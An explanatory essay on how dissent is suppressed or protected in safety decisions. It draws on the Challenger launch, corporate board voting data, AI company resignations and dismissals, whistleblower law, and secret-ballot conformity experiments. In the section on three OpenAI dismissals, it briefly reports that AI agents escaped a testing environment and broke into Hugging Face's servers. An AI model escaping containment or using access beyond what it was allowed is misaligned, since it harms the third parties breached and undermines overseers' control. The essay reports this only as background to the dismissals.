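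Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

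Lund recanted, while Boisjoly lost the argument but kept his position. About ten engineers were in the room during the break, and by Boisjoly's account none of them ever spoke in favour of launching. But Mason could leave the engineers out of the decision, so he did not have to persuade them. Once the decision passed to four managers, Lund, who had spoken for a united engineering staff, was outnumbered.

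Lund might have had good reason to change his mind. Mason told the Commission that during the half-hour break they had discussed tests in which O-rings still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of them. Mulloy had two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, although in a test device, not an actual joint. A careful dissenter would give this evidence some weight. But the tests on cut rings measured how much damage a ring could take, whereas the engineers feared that cold would slow it down, and nobody seems to have learned anything new about cold during the break.

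### From "show it is safe" to "show it is unsafe"

Lund gave the Commission a different explanation. Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, he said, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Lund did not notice the change until several days later, but Boisjoly had felt it during the call.

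The two questions can have opposite answers on the same evidence. Suppose the engineers had put the chance of a disastrous seal failure at 20%. (The figure is invented, since Boisjoly could not give one.) The group would wait if it had to be 99% sure of safety to launch, but it would launch if it had to be 90% sure of disaster to wait. Lund could therefore have reversed his recommendation without changing his estimate of the danger.

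When the burden of proof shifts, missing data also starts to count against the people objecting. No shuttle had flown below 53°F. That was a reason to wait if the engineers had to show that the launch was safe, but it weakened their argument if they had to show that it was unsafe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, suggested to Boisjoly that he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail. He couldn't have found it, Feynman said, because five of the joints on Challenger's own flight did not fail. Boisjoly agreed.

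Late in a project, the burden of proof tends to shift to the reviewer, even if nobody announces it, because the schedule makes going ahead the default. Early on, the team asks for permission to continue, but once a date is set, a reviewer who objects is asking for a change, and people expect whoever asks for a change to justify it.

Mulloy's argument has some merit. If an unknown were enough to stop a launch, nothing would ever launch, and Thiokol had accepted the seals on warmer flights. But the engineers had a physical reason to expect cold to slow the seal, and the worst soot had come from the coldest launch.

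Mason's request that Lund think as a manager mattered for a similar reason. Lund's job, like that of Asch's subjects, was to report what he saw, which for him meant what the engineering evidence supported. The request gave him a different question to answer, which left none of the four judging the engineering evidence.

### Slow acceptance or groupthink?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Lund's account doesn't contradict it, but customer pressure alone doesn't explain why the engineers' argument seemed so weak to experienced people.

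In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed this difficulty to what she called the normalisation of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* uses her idea to examine the teleconference before the launch. Each time the shuttle survived a flight with a damaged O-ring, engineers and managers explained the damage and widened their idea of what was acceptable, mostly while following their own rules. By January 1986, they could cite years of flights as evidence that some damage was normal.

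The Commission's record supports much of this. In 1985 NASA restricted further launches because of seal damage, and Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, testified that the booster project did not consider O-ring erosion an anomaly, so nobody logged it as one. The Commission wrote that managers at NASA and Thiokol at first did not see the faulty joint as a problem, later left it unrepaired, and finally accepted it as "an acceptable flight risk".

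The psychologist Irving Janis had earlier proposed a different explanation for bad group decisions. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves, pressure anyone who speaks up, and then mistake silence for agreement.

The Challenger launch decision only partly fits Janis's theory of groupthink, which concerns a group that avoids conflict. Nobody answered when Reinartz asked for disagreement, and William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he had understood from Reinartz that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. But the people on the call belonged to two organisations in three states, and the engineers objected loudly for hours.

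Groupthink also has weak experimental support. In 1977 Matie Flowers ran an experiment with student teams, varying how well members knew one another and whether leaders encouraged discussion. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether members were friends or strangers, which Janis thought crucial, made no clear difference. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued in 1993 that most of the support for groupthink came from case studies of fiascos, and that researchers who start from a fiasco will usually find signs of bad discussion. Groups with the same habits may also make good decisions.

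Vaughan's account better explains why the engineers faced such a high standard of proof. It doesn't explain as well why the managers changed their minds in half an hour, since cold this severe was new to everyone and Thiokol had begun the evening by refusing to accept it. The customer's anger and the shrinking of the group to four managers seem more important there. The two accounts also suggest different remedies, because inviting more open debate would help against groupthink, but a group that has slowly redefined what counts as dangerous can debate openly and still reach the wrong answer.

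### The dissenter's own signature

People who object late have usually already written or signed documents that supported going ahead. On January 9, Kilminster had certified Challenger's boosters as ready to fly, and the certificate did not mention O-ring problems. Boisjoly's main chart came unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington. It listed his worries, but also the reasoning that had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions.

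Earlier approvals can also change how a dissenter reads new evidence. Schultze et al. (2012) found that people responsible for starting a course of action judged later information in a way that favoured reinvesting, and that this bias partly explained why they escalated their commitment. A safety reviewer who approved the last three versions of a model may therefore see a bad test result as a quirk of the test, without yet having formed a doubt she could hide.

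A dissenter who objects late has to explain why she didn't object earlier. Her colleagues can take her earlier silence as evidence that the problem is minor. They can also see the objection as inconsistent, and a dissenter who seems inconsistent loses much of her influence. Her best answer is to name what has changed, as Thiokol's engineers did when they said that the forecast was outside all their experience. It's harder when the evidence hasn't changed and she now thinks she was wrong all along, because she has to admit that her judgment failed while asking the group to trust it now.

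Bob Ebeling, the engineer who called the first meeting about the cold, did not confront Thiokol's managers that night. Ten years later he said on television that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

One remedy is to have someone else judge the later decision. FORRT lists a 2022 study of whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation, and records its outcome as mixed. A newcomer has no earlier approval of her own to defend, but she also knows less about the project and may trust the people who handed it over.

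### How the same steps could run in an AI release

Suppose a company announces that it will release a model on June 15 and gives its safety reviewer 28 days for testing. The training run finishes late, and then a rival launches a similar model. The company keeps its date, which leaves the reviewer nine days.

She is looking for a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 10,000 relevant conversations, and she can test 1,000 conversations a day. She would have had a 94% chance of seeing it at least once in 28 days, but she has a 59% chance in nine. If users have a million such conversations a day after release, the model will give the dangerous answer in about 100 of them every day.

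The lost 19 days are a reason to wait if the company must show that the model is safe. But if the reviewer must show that it is dangerous, losing those days makes a release more likely, because she will probably find less evidence in a shorter test. The company has then weakened her case without having to argue with her.

Suppose she does see the answer once, on the eighth day. The head of product points out that the previous model did the same, that she approved it, and that no one has reported any harm. She can't show by tomorrow that it would happen with real users. The chief executive thanks her for her work and asks her to think about the company as a whole. She has heard the same arguments Lund did, all made politely.

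An AI company differs from Thiokol in ways that could help or hurt a dissenter. It can release a model to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, so it can reasonably accept weaker proof of safety. It can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because others will have copied them. The dissenter may also have less formal power than Thiokol, whose refusal would apparently have stopped the launch.

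### When pressing on is right

Continuing a troubled project can be reasonable. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that much of what looks like the sunk cost fallacy is a sensible way to learn, since anyone who drops each project when a better one appears will never finish any. It quotes McAfee and colleagues, who point out that past spending can carry information. A team that has invested more is often nearer to success, but a project that has overrun its budget may be harder than anyone thought.

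A company should also tolerate more risk late in a project than early, because less of the cost remains. Suppose a system will be worth 120 units and cost 100 to build, and that releasing it will do 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous. Before starting, the company can expect a gain of 20 before counting possible harm, so it should go ahead only if the chance of danger is below 2%. Once it has spent 90, finishing costs only 10 more and brings a gain of 110, so releasing the system is better than abandoning it if the chance of danger is below 11%.

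At a 5% chance, the company should never have started the project, but it would be wrong to scrap it now. A director who says "we've come too far to stop" may be making this sound argument.

But a safety dissenter usually asks for a delay. If a delay costs 5 units and lets the team find and fix any danger, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.5%, regardless of the 90 units already spent. At a 5% chance of danger, releasing now has an expected value of 60 units, compared with 105 for delaying. The company's past spending is a reason to finish the system, but not to skip a month of testing.

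A group can check its reasons for going ahead by imagining that someone new takes over the project this morning, with the same test results and no past decisions to defend. If the newcomer would wait, the group is probably going ahead because of its history with the project. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a version of this test in which people pretend they have just been teleported into their present situation.

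Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, came close to asking this while his colleagues in Utah were off the line. He had worked on the booster programme for less than three years. He could see why NASA disputed a 53-degree limit, but he understood that the boosters were supposed to be qualified only down to 40°F, and the forecast was 26°F. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree figure applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald told him this was asinine, because there was so much propellant that its average temperature would stay warm even after several hours at a hundred below zero.

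## What does dissent cost directors and staff, and what protects them?

Allan McDonald told the Rogers Commission about his colleagues' objections to launching Challenger, and his employer, Thiokol, then took away most of his duties. The company put him in charge of redesigning the boosters only after members of Congress threatened its contracts. Roger Boisjoly also testified, and he left the company after colleagues shunned him. Punishing one dissenter can lead others to recant or keep quiet, because they see what might happen to them if they hold out.

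Researchers know most about the costs of dissent on company boards, because some records name the directors who voted no. The evidence on AI company staff is limited to individual cases.

### How often directors vote no

Directors rarely vote against the chief executive. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) read a year of complete minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. Of the 1,037 decisions, about 2.5% went wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal, and about 3.3% were not unanimous. On business questions, boards refused only 1% of proposals. Management put forward a single option 99% of the time.

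The directors disagreed more than these votes show. At two of the companies, the board thought the proposed budget needed large cuts. One board demanded a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive said that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the whole board recanted and approved the budget. A vote count would record that decision as support.

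A much larger sample comes from China, where listed companies have had to publish independent directors' dissenting votes since 2004. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao found 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which an independent director voted no or abstained. They estimated that dissent occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings. Only about 6% of independent directors dissented at least once in those nine years. In roughly two-thirds of the cases the dissenter was alone, and 92% of the proposals passed anyway.

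Dissent may be rarer in China than elsewhere because it has to be public. Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, suspect that this requirement makes companies work harder to settle disagreements before the vote. But dissent was also uncommon in the Israeli minutes, which were private.

### Why directors stay silent

In 1998 the economist Vincent Warther proposed a model of boards in which management can eject a director who votes against it, unless a majority of the board does the same. Directors care about the company's value, but they also want to keep their seats. Each has a private impression of how well management is doing and doesn't know what the others think, so a director who votes no risks being alone and losing her seat.

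A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this produces silence. Three directors vote at the same time on whether to block a release, and two votes are enough to block it. One director thinks the release is dangerous. Her vote to block changes the outcome only if exactly one of the others also votes to block, and she loses her seat only if neither does.

Suppose a director thinks each of the other two has a 10% chance of voting no. If she votes no, there is an 18% chance that her vote is decisive and an 81% chance that she is alone. Voting no is worthwhile only if she cares at least 4.5 times as much about blocking the release as about keeping her seat. If she thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of voting no, she needs to care only half as much about blocking the release as about keeping her seat.

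The others are making the same calculation about her. If all three expect the others to stay silent, each can sensibly do the same, even if all of them think the release is dangerous. A small sign that someone else will vote no can then turn a unanimous yes into a unanimous no. Boards in Warther's model therefore look passive for long periods and act only when the evidence against management is strong. Ilya Sutskever waited a year for OpenAI's board to change, which fits this pattern well.

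Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach say their results agree with Warther's prediction that boards will usually back management. But their sample also suggests that fear of removal can't be the only reason. Government ministers appointed the Israeli directors, and chief executives were not allowed to sit on the boards, so the executives presumably had much less power over directors than Warther assumes. The directors still voted together about 97% of the time. Some of that unanimity must come from courtesy, honest agreement, or chief executives proposing only what they expect the board to accept.

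### What happens to directors who dissent

Chinese directors who dissented were more likely to lose their seats. Jiang and colleagues found that companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters for a second term, compared with 55.6% of other directors. Dissenters also left before their term ended more often (10.7% against 7.1%). Among directors on the same board, dissenting roughly doubled the odds of an early departure. The effect was clear only for younger and less well-known directors.

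Roberto (2018), in *Boards of Directors*, quotes a similar finding from a study by Juan Ma and Ithai Stern that dissenters were more than twice as likely as other directors to lose their board seats. Women who dissented were more likely to lose their seats than men who did.

Some of these directors may have dissented because they were already leaving. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), the journal version of Khanna and Ma's study, found that dissent was more likely in the 60 days before the director or the board's chair departed, and after the chair who had appointed the director had gone. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters weren't giving up directing altogether, since those with other board seats lost them no faster than their colleagues did. But some dissenters could still have decided to leave one particular board and spoken freely on the way out. The raw figures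 therefore probably overstate somewhat what directors lose by dissenting.

Dissent also had a small benefit. Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues on the same board who had voted yes, or about 9% of the seats a typical director held. Directors with no other seats or press coverage accounted for most of the gain, perhaps because companies that wanted a vigilant director had no other way of identifying them.

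A second study of Chinese directors, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, found that vigilant directors tended to lose directorships and that companies did not reward them in the long run, possibly because many companies prefer lax directors. The two results are hard to reconcile without a common measure of vigilance, but neither suggests that a director can count on dissent to help her career.

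The clearest benefit of dissent was legal protection. When Chinese regulators punished a company, they also penalised about 44% of its independent directors. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the risk was about 31% for a director who had dissented on the matter. The rest of the board seems to have benefited too, since regulators tended to be lenient with all its members if anyone had objected. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties* reports that Chinese directors voted against management more often after a director in their network was penalised for negligence. This suggests that directors speak up more when they could also be penalised for staying silent.

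Directors of AI companies usually face no such penalty for staying silent about safety, because regulators have few grounds for penalising a director who approved a release that later proved harmful. The consequences therefore fall mostly on the person who objects. Khanna and Ma describe a dilemma for Chinese directors that also applies here. A director needs a public reputation for vigilance and a private reputation for being friendly with the people who appoint directors.

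### Contracts and shares

Much of an executive's or researcher's wealth may be in shares that she can't yet sell. Shares normally vest over time, which means the employee comes to own them in stages.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or mention the promise itself. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

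Those terms applied after people left, but they could also deter current staff from objecting. An employee who knew about them would realize that if she resigned over a dispute, she might have to choose between keeping her savings and explaining why she had left. But few people knew about the terms until they were leaving, so the terms probably silenced former staff more than they deterred current ones.

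Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced that he was leaving because he thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had worked there for four months and that his shares would have started to vest after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Mills he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

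Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He was not withdrawing or defending an objection to any particular release, so we can learn little from his case about how Anthropic treats a colleague who tries to stop a launch. His case does show how a vesting date can discourage dissent. Someone with a serious concern two months before that date has a strong reason to wait until after it, when the release may already have happened.

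### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment in July and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

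OpenAI said the three safety team members it dismissed had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

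The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in speech but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had opened an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety bodies, says that the executive had given Wang access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed. All three deny leaking information to the press.

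Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders about internal matters and that Wang saw an email she shouldn't have. They disagree about whether the rules allowed this. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the policies and OpenAI's findings, so retaliation is unproven. None of the three is known to have voted against a decision or refused to approve one.

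The dismissals could deter dissent even if they were justified. Colleagues who see a guard escort a safety researcher out, and hear no specific reason, can't tell which actions could get them fired. They may avoid raising an awkward finding with METR even if the rules permit it. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a clear rule on outside contact, as the letter requests. The letter urged colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission". Wang's public statement was blunter, warning that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

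### Leaving or staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse: exit, which means leaving it, and voice, which means trying to change it from within. A member has a stronger voice when her colleagues know that she might leave, because they would rather keep her. But if the members who care most about quality leave first, the people who stay are less likely to complain.

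Hirschman also explained why leaving may not satisfy someone who objects to what an organisation does to the public. A customer who dislikes a product can buy another, but a researcher who thinks a company's AI could cause a catastrophe would still be exposed to that risk after resigning.

This gives a dissenter a serious argument for staying. If she stays, she has information, colleagues who know her and perhaps a vote. If she resigns, the majority may replace her with someone who agrees with them. But the same argument can justify staying through almost anything, because the worse the company becomes, the more necessary her presence seems. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government. They lost influence as their colleagues came to treat them as resident doubters, listening politely and discounting what they said.

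Coxon's resignation shows that quitting can bring wide attention to a warning. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) describes a broader response among American lawmakers than earlier warnings from AI company staff had received. But Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found little urgency among the congressional leaders who decide what gets a vote, and one senior Democrat said, "I think he's wrong." Giving up his shares probably made Coxon more believable, since it meant his warning cost him money.

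Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept working there. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. So at least one senior employee could criticise the industry's course, including his employer's, without resigning, though he may not have been as free to criticise a specific launch.

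Directors who leave publicly may also have some effect. In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) studied 52 announcements of outside directors' resignations from American companies between 1990 and 2003. Half of the directors said they were too busy, and the other half criticised the company or described a conflict. In the six months after the announcements, management changed more often and share prices beat the market. The researchers credit public criticism for putting pressure on the boards. But only about 26 resignations were critical, and most of those came from companies already doing badly, where some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

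Whether it is better to resign or stay depends on where the dissenter has influence. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and had little power over its decisions, so he probably gained influence by leaving. But a member of a committee that can stop a release would lose a vote that few people have if she resigned, and she could make that protest only once.

### The power to stop a release

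A safety dissenter is better protected if she sits on a committee that can stop a release, because executives then have to persuade the committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this power on paper. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, it can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

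In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has worked on testing AI models for the US government. The Foundation said that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". According to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* describes him as joining both boards.

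Christiano doesn't report to OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues can't say that raising a safety objection is outside his job. But only the committee as a whole can halt a release, so he probably needs other members to agree with him. He may also depend on company staff for test results.

The commitments describe a power to step in, so a model is released unless the committee acts. A member who wants to stop a release must win over the others before the launch date. If major models instead needed the committee's approval, the burden of proof would shift to the company, and a hesitant committee would delay the launch.

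It is also unclear how often the committee has used its power to delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined in November 2025 to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. If it never has, the power may still be working because staff fix problems before the committee sees them, or a majority may never have been willing to say no. Publishing the number of delayed releases, without details, would help outsiders tell these possibilities apart.

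### Control over who keeps a seat

In Warther's model, directors fear voting no because management can remove them from the board. A company can reduce that fear by giving someone other than management control over appointments.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. A director elected by the trust can oppose a release knowing that people who hold no company stock directly will decide whether she stays. This protection should be strongest for directors who have no shares or job at the company.

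Under the same filing, a single share held through a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. The founders' control should make it harder for outside investors to punish a cautious board, as investors and staff together did at OpenAI in 2023. It gives much less protection to an executive or director who disagrees with the founders. The trust does not protect employees, whom the chief executive can still dismiss.

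Fixed terms offer a simpler protection. Chinese independent directors may serve at most two terms at one company. Jiang and colleagues found that when a board split over a proposal, directors in their second and last term were about five percentage points more likely to dissent than those in their first. Experience in the industry did not explain the difference. Second-term directors had no reappointment to lose, which is consistent with the 2015 finding that dissent rises just before a departure. A safety committee whose members each served one long, nonrenewable term might therefore hear more objections, but it would lose each member when she knew the most about the company.

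### Publishing the reason for a resignation

To warn shareholders, American law requires a listed company to disclose it within four business days when a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices. The company does this under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, a notice filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the public filing must also include any letter the director wrote resigning in protest.

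In principle, this strengthens a dissenter's position before she resigns, because the board knows her departure could become news. When Jared Dourdeville left Harley-Davidson's board in April 2025, he criticised the company's culture and oversight in a five-page letter. Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, reports that the share price fell about 11% after the announcement.

In practice, companies almost never report a disagreement. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) examined 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. Four filings cited a disagreement, about one in a thousand. Companies don't have to give the same explanation when an executive leaves, so this rate understates how often they report disagreements with directors. But even if only a quarter of the resignations were directors',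 the rate would still be about four in a thousand.

Some of the silent resignations followed disputes. Facebook's parent company, Meta, reported no disagreement when the investor Peter Thiel left its board, but later reports described his frustration with its plans for virtual worlds, which he had voiced at his last board meeting. Companies have reason to avoid the word "disagreement", since it can lead to lawsuits and bad press. Directors have reason to avoid it too, because boards see dissenting directors as troublemakers and may not hire them again, according to Eckstein and Granov.

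Directors who resign can also be sued. In two Delaware cases, Puda Coal and Fuqi, shareholders sued independent directors who had resigned after discovering wrongdoing at their companies. Gallagher's *Yes, board members can resign except when they can't* explains that the court refused to dismiss the suits because it could not rule out that resigning had itself breached the directors' duty. A director who wants to resign in protest should therefore get legal advice and put her reasons in writing first.

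The rule did not apply to OpenAI in 2023 because its shares weren't publicly traded. It will cover Anthropic once Anthropic's shares are publicly traded. It would help the public learn why a director left, but it wouldn't require any disclosure about a director who recants and stays.

### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. They matter in California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, because employers there can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. But older laws mainly protect reports of illegal acts, and releasing a risky model is often legal.

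California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

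The act is a real protection for a safety reviewer who has evidence of a serious danger. It has three gaps that matter here:

- It covers employees, so an outside director who objects to a release gets nothing from it.
- It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the reporter or the problem. An independent evaluator such as METR is not on that list, so Korbak could not have relied on this provision for his conversations with METR.
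- A dissenter may think that a release is careless without having reasonable cause to believe that it threatens a catastrophe. Most disagreements about how much testing is enough are probably of this kind.

European law protects more people. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers covers employees, contractors, shareholders and members of company boards, including non-executive directors. Since August 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. If a person suffers after reporting, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. She may go to the press if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The report must concern a breach of the law, though, so a director who thinks a lawful release is unwise is not protected in Europe either.

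The two laws help mainly by making the threat of dismissal less frightening, though a lawsuit takes years and a launch may be days away. They can't protect a dissenter from being disliked, and they don't give her objection any weight in the meeting.

### Official channels for dissent

Some government agencies give staff a formal way to disagree, so that a dissenter doesn't have to choose between dropping her objection and taking it outside the agency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, has two such procedures. An employee who disagrees with a document can refuse to sign it and attach her reasons. She can also file a "differing professional opinion" against a decision the agency has already made. A panel then reviews the opinion, with a member chosen from names she suggests. A senior manager rules on it, and she can appeal.

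In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the agency's senior inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used this second process to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could survive an earthquake on newly discovered faults. The agency rejected his opinion the following year, but it had to answer him in writing, and the plant's critics could later read both sides. The process doesn't remove the fear of punishment. An internal study that the agency completed in 2018 described employees who believed that expressing a differing view had hurt their careers.

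The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Any employee can send a message disagreeing with policy, the department's planning staff must reply, and the rules forbid reprisals. Diplomats used it only about 120 times in its first 40 years. In 2017 about a thousand employees signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, and the White House press secretary said that they should "either get with the program or they can go". In July 2021 a group of diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn the Secretary of State that Afghan forces could soon collapse. The channel couldn't make him act on the warning soon enough, and the Taliban took the city a month later.

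NASA's procedure is closest to what a safety committee would need. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the agency gave its engineering and safety staff a chain of command separate from the managers who run each project. Under its rules, each team member can also agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. Both sides then write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for differing, and send the document to the next level of management. The dissent can go as high as the head of NASA.

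The procedure was tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank, as it had on Columbia. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not press them further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely. Scolese became the agency's third-ranking official the next year and its acting head in 2009, so his recorded vote against the launch evidently did not ruin his career.

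Scolese and O'Connor were senior, there were two of them, and they didn't report to the manager running the shuttle programme. A junior engineer might have fared worse. But they retreated strategically, without complying.

An AI company could offer the same three options at every release meeting and record each person's choice. A safety reviewer who expects to lose could then disagree and still support the launch, without claiming to have been persuaded. The record would also help her at the next release, when someone might otherwise say she had approved the last one.

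## Does a secret ballot help?

A secret ballot hides the dissenter's name, so nobody knows whom to punish. NASA's dissent procedure instead records her name and then tries to protect her. A secret ballot works against normative influence, the pressure to win approval or avoid anger, because no one sees how she voted. It does little about informational influence, which comes from treating other people's judgments as evidence. A director who has heard six colleagues call a model safe may decide that she misread the tests, and vote for release even in private.

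It therefore matters when the members vote. A board can vote privately before anyone has spoken, so no one's opinion can sway the others. It can discuss the question openly and vote privately at the end. Or members can give their views anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers after each round, as in the Delphi method.

### How much pressure secrecy removes

Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, measured both kinds of influence in the same people. They tested 21 young women at King's College London, each seated with three female confederates. A screen showed a grey square, and everyone rated its shade from 0 to 100. The confederates always answered first, aloud. The participant then spoke her answer in some rounds and typed it in others. In two-thirds of these rounds, the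 confederates' answers were about 15 points off.

When everyone typed, the participants missed the true shade by 1.4 points on average. The confederates' wrong answers moved participants 4.3 points toward those answers when they had to speak, but only 1.5 points when they could type. Secrecy therefore removed about two-thirds of the group's effect. The remaining third presumably came from participants treating the others' answers as evidence, since they had nothing to gain by pretending. These shares are rough because there were only 21 participants.

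Sowden and colleagues also report two older comparisons that used Solomon Asch's line-judging task. The table sets them beside a later experiment on rank.

| What people judged | Others would see the answer | Private answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, in Asch's study | 43% went along | 12.5% went along |
| Lines, in a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues | 58% | 33% |
| Shades, in Sowden and colleagues' study | moved 4.3 points | moved 1.5 points |
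| Pictures, against a higher-ranked partner | 41% | 20% |
| Pictures, against a lower-ranked partner | 12% | 10% |

Deutsch and Gerard also found that people conformed less when they answered anonymously, but in Heerdink's experiment the difference between public and private votes was small enough to be due to chance.

*Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2021) reports an experiment on rank with 60 students at Korea University. The students took two perception tests and were told that they ranked between two other players, who didn't exist, and that the higher-ranked player would later decide how much of a sum of money to share with them. Each student then said whether they liked an abstract picture, saw one player's opinion, and rated the picture again. A symbol showed whether the other players would see the second rating.

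When the higher-ranked player disagreed, students switched sides 41% of the time if the players would see their answer and 20% if they wouldn't. Secrecy made almost no difference when the lower-ranked player disagreed. The students who most feared other people's disapproval gave way to the higher-ranked player more often than other students did, but only when their answers were public.

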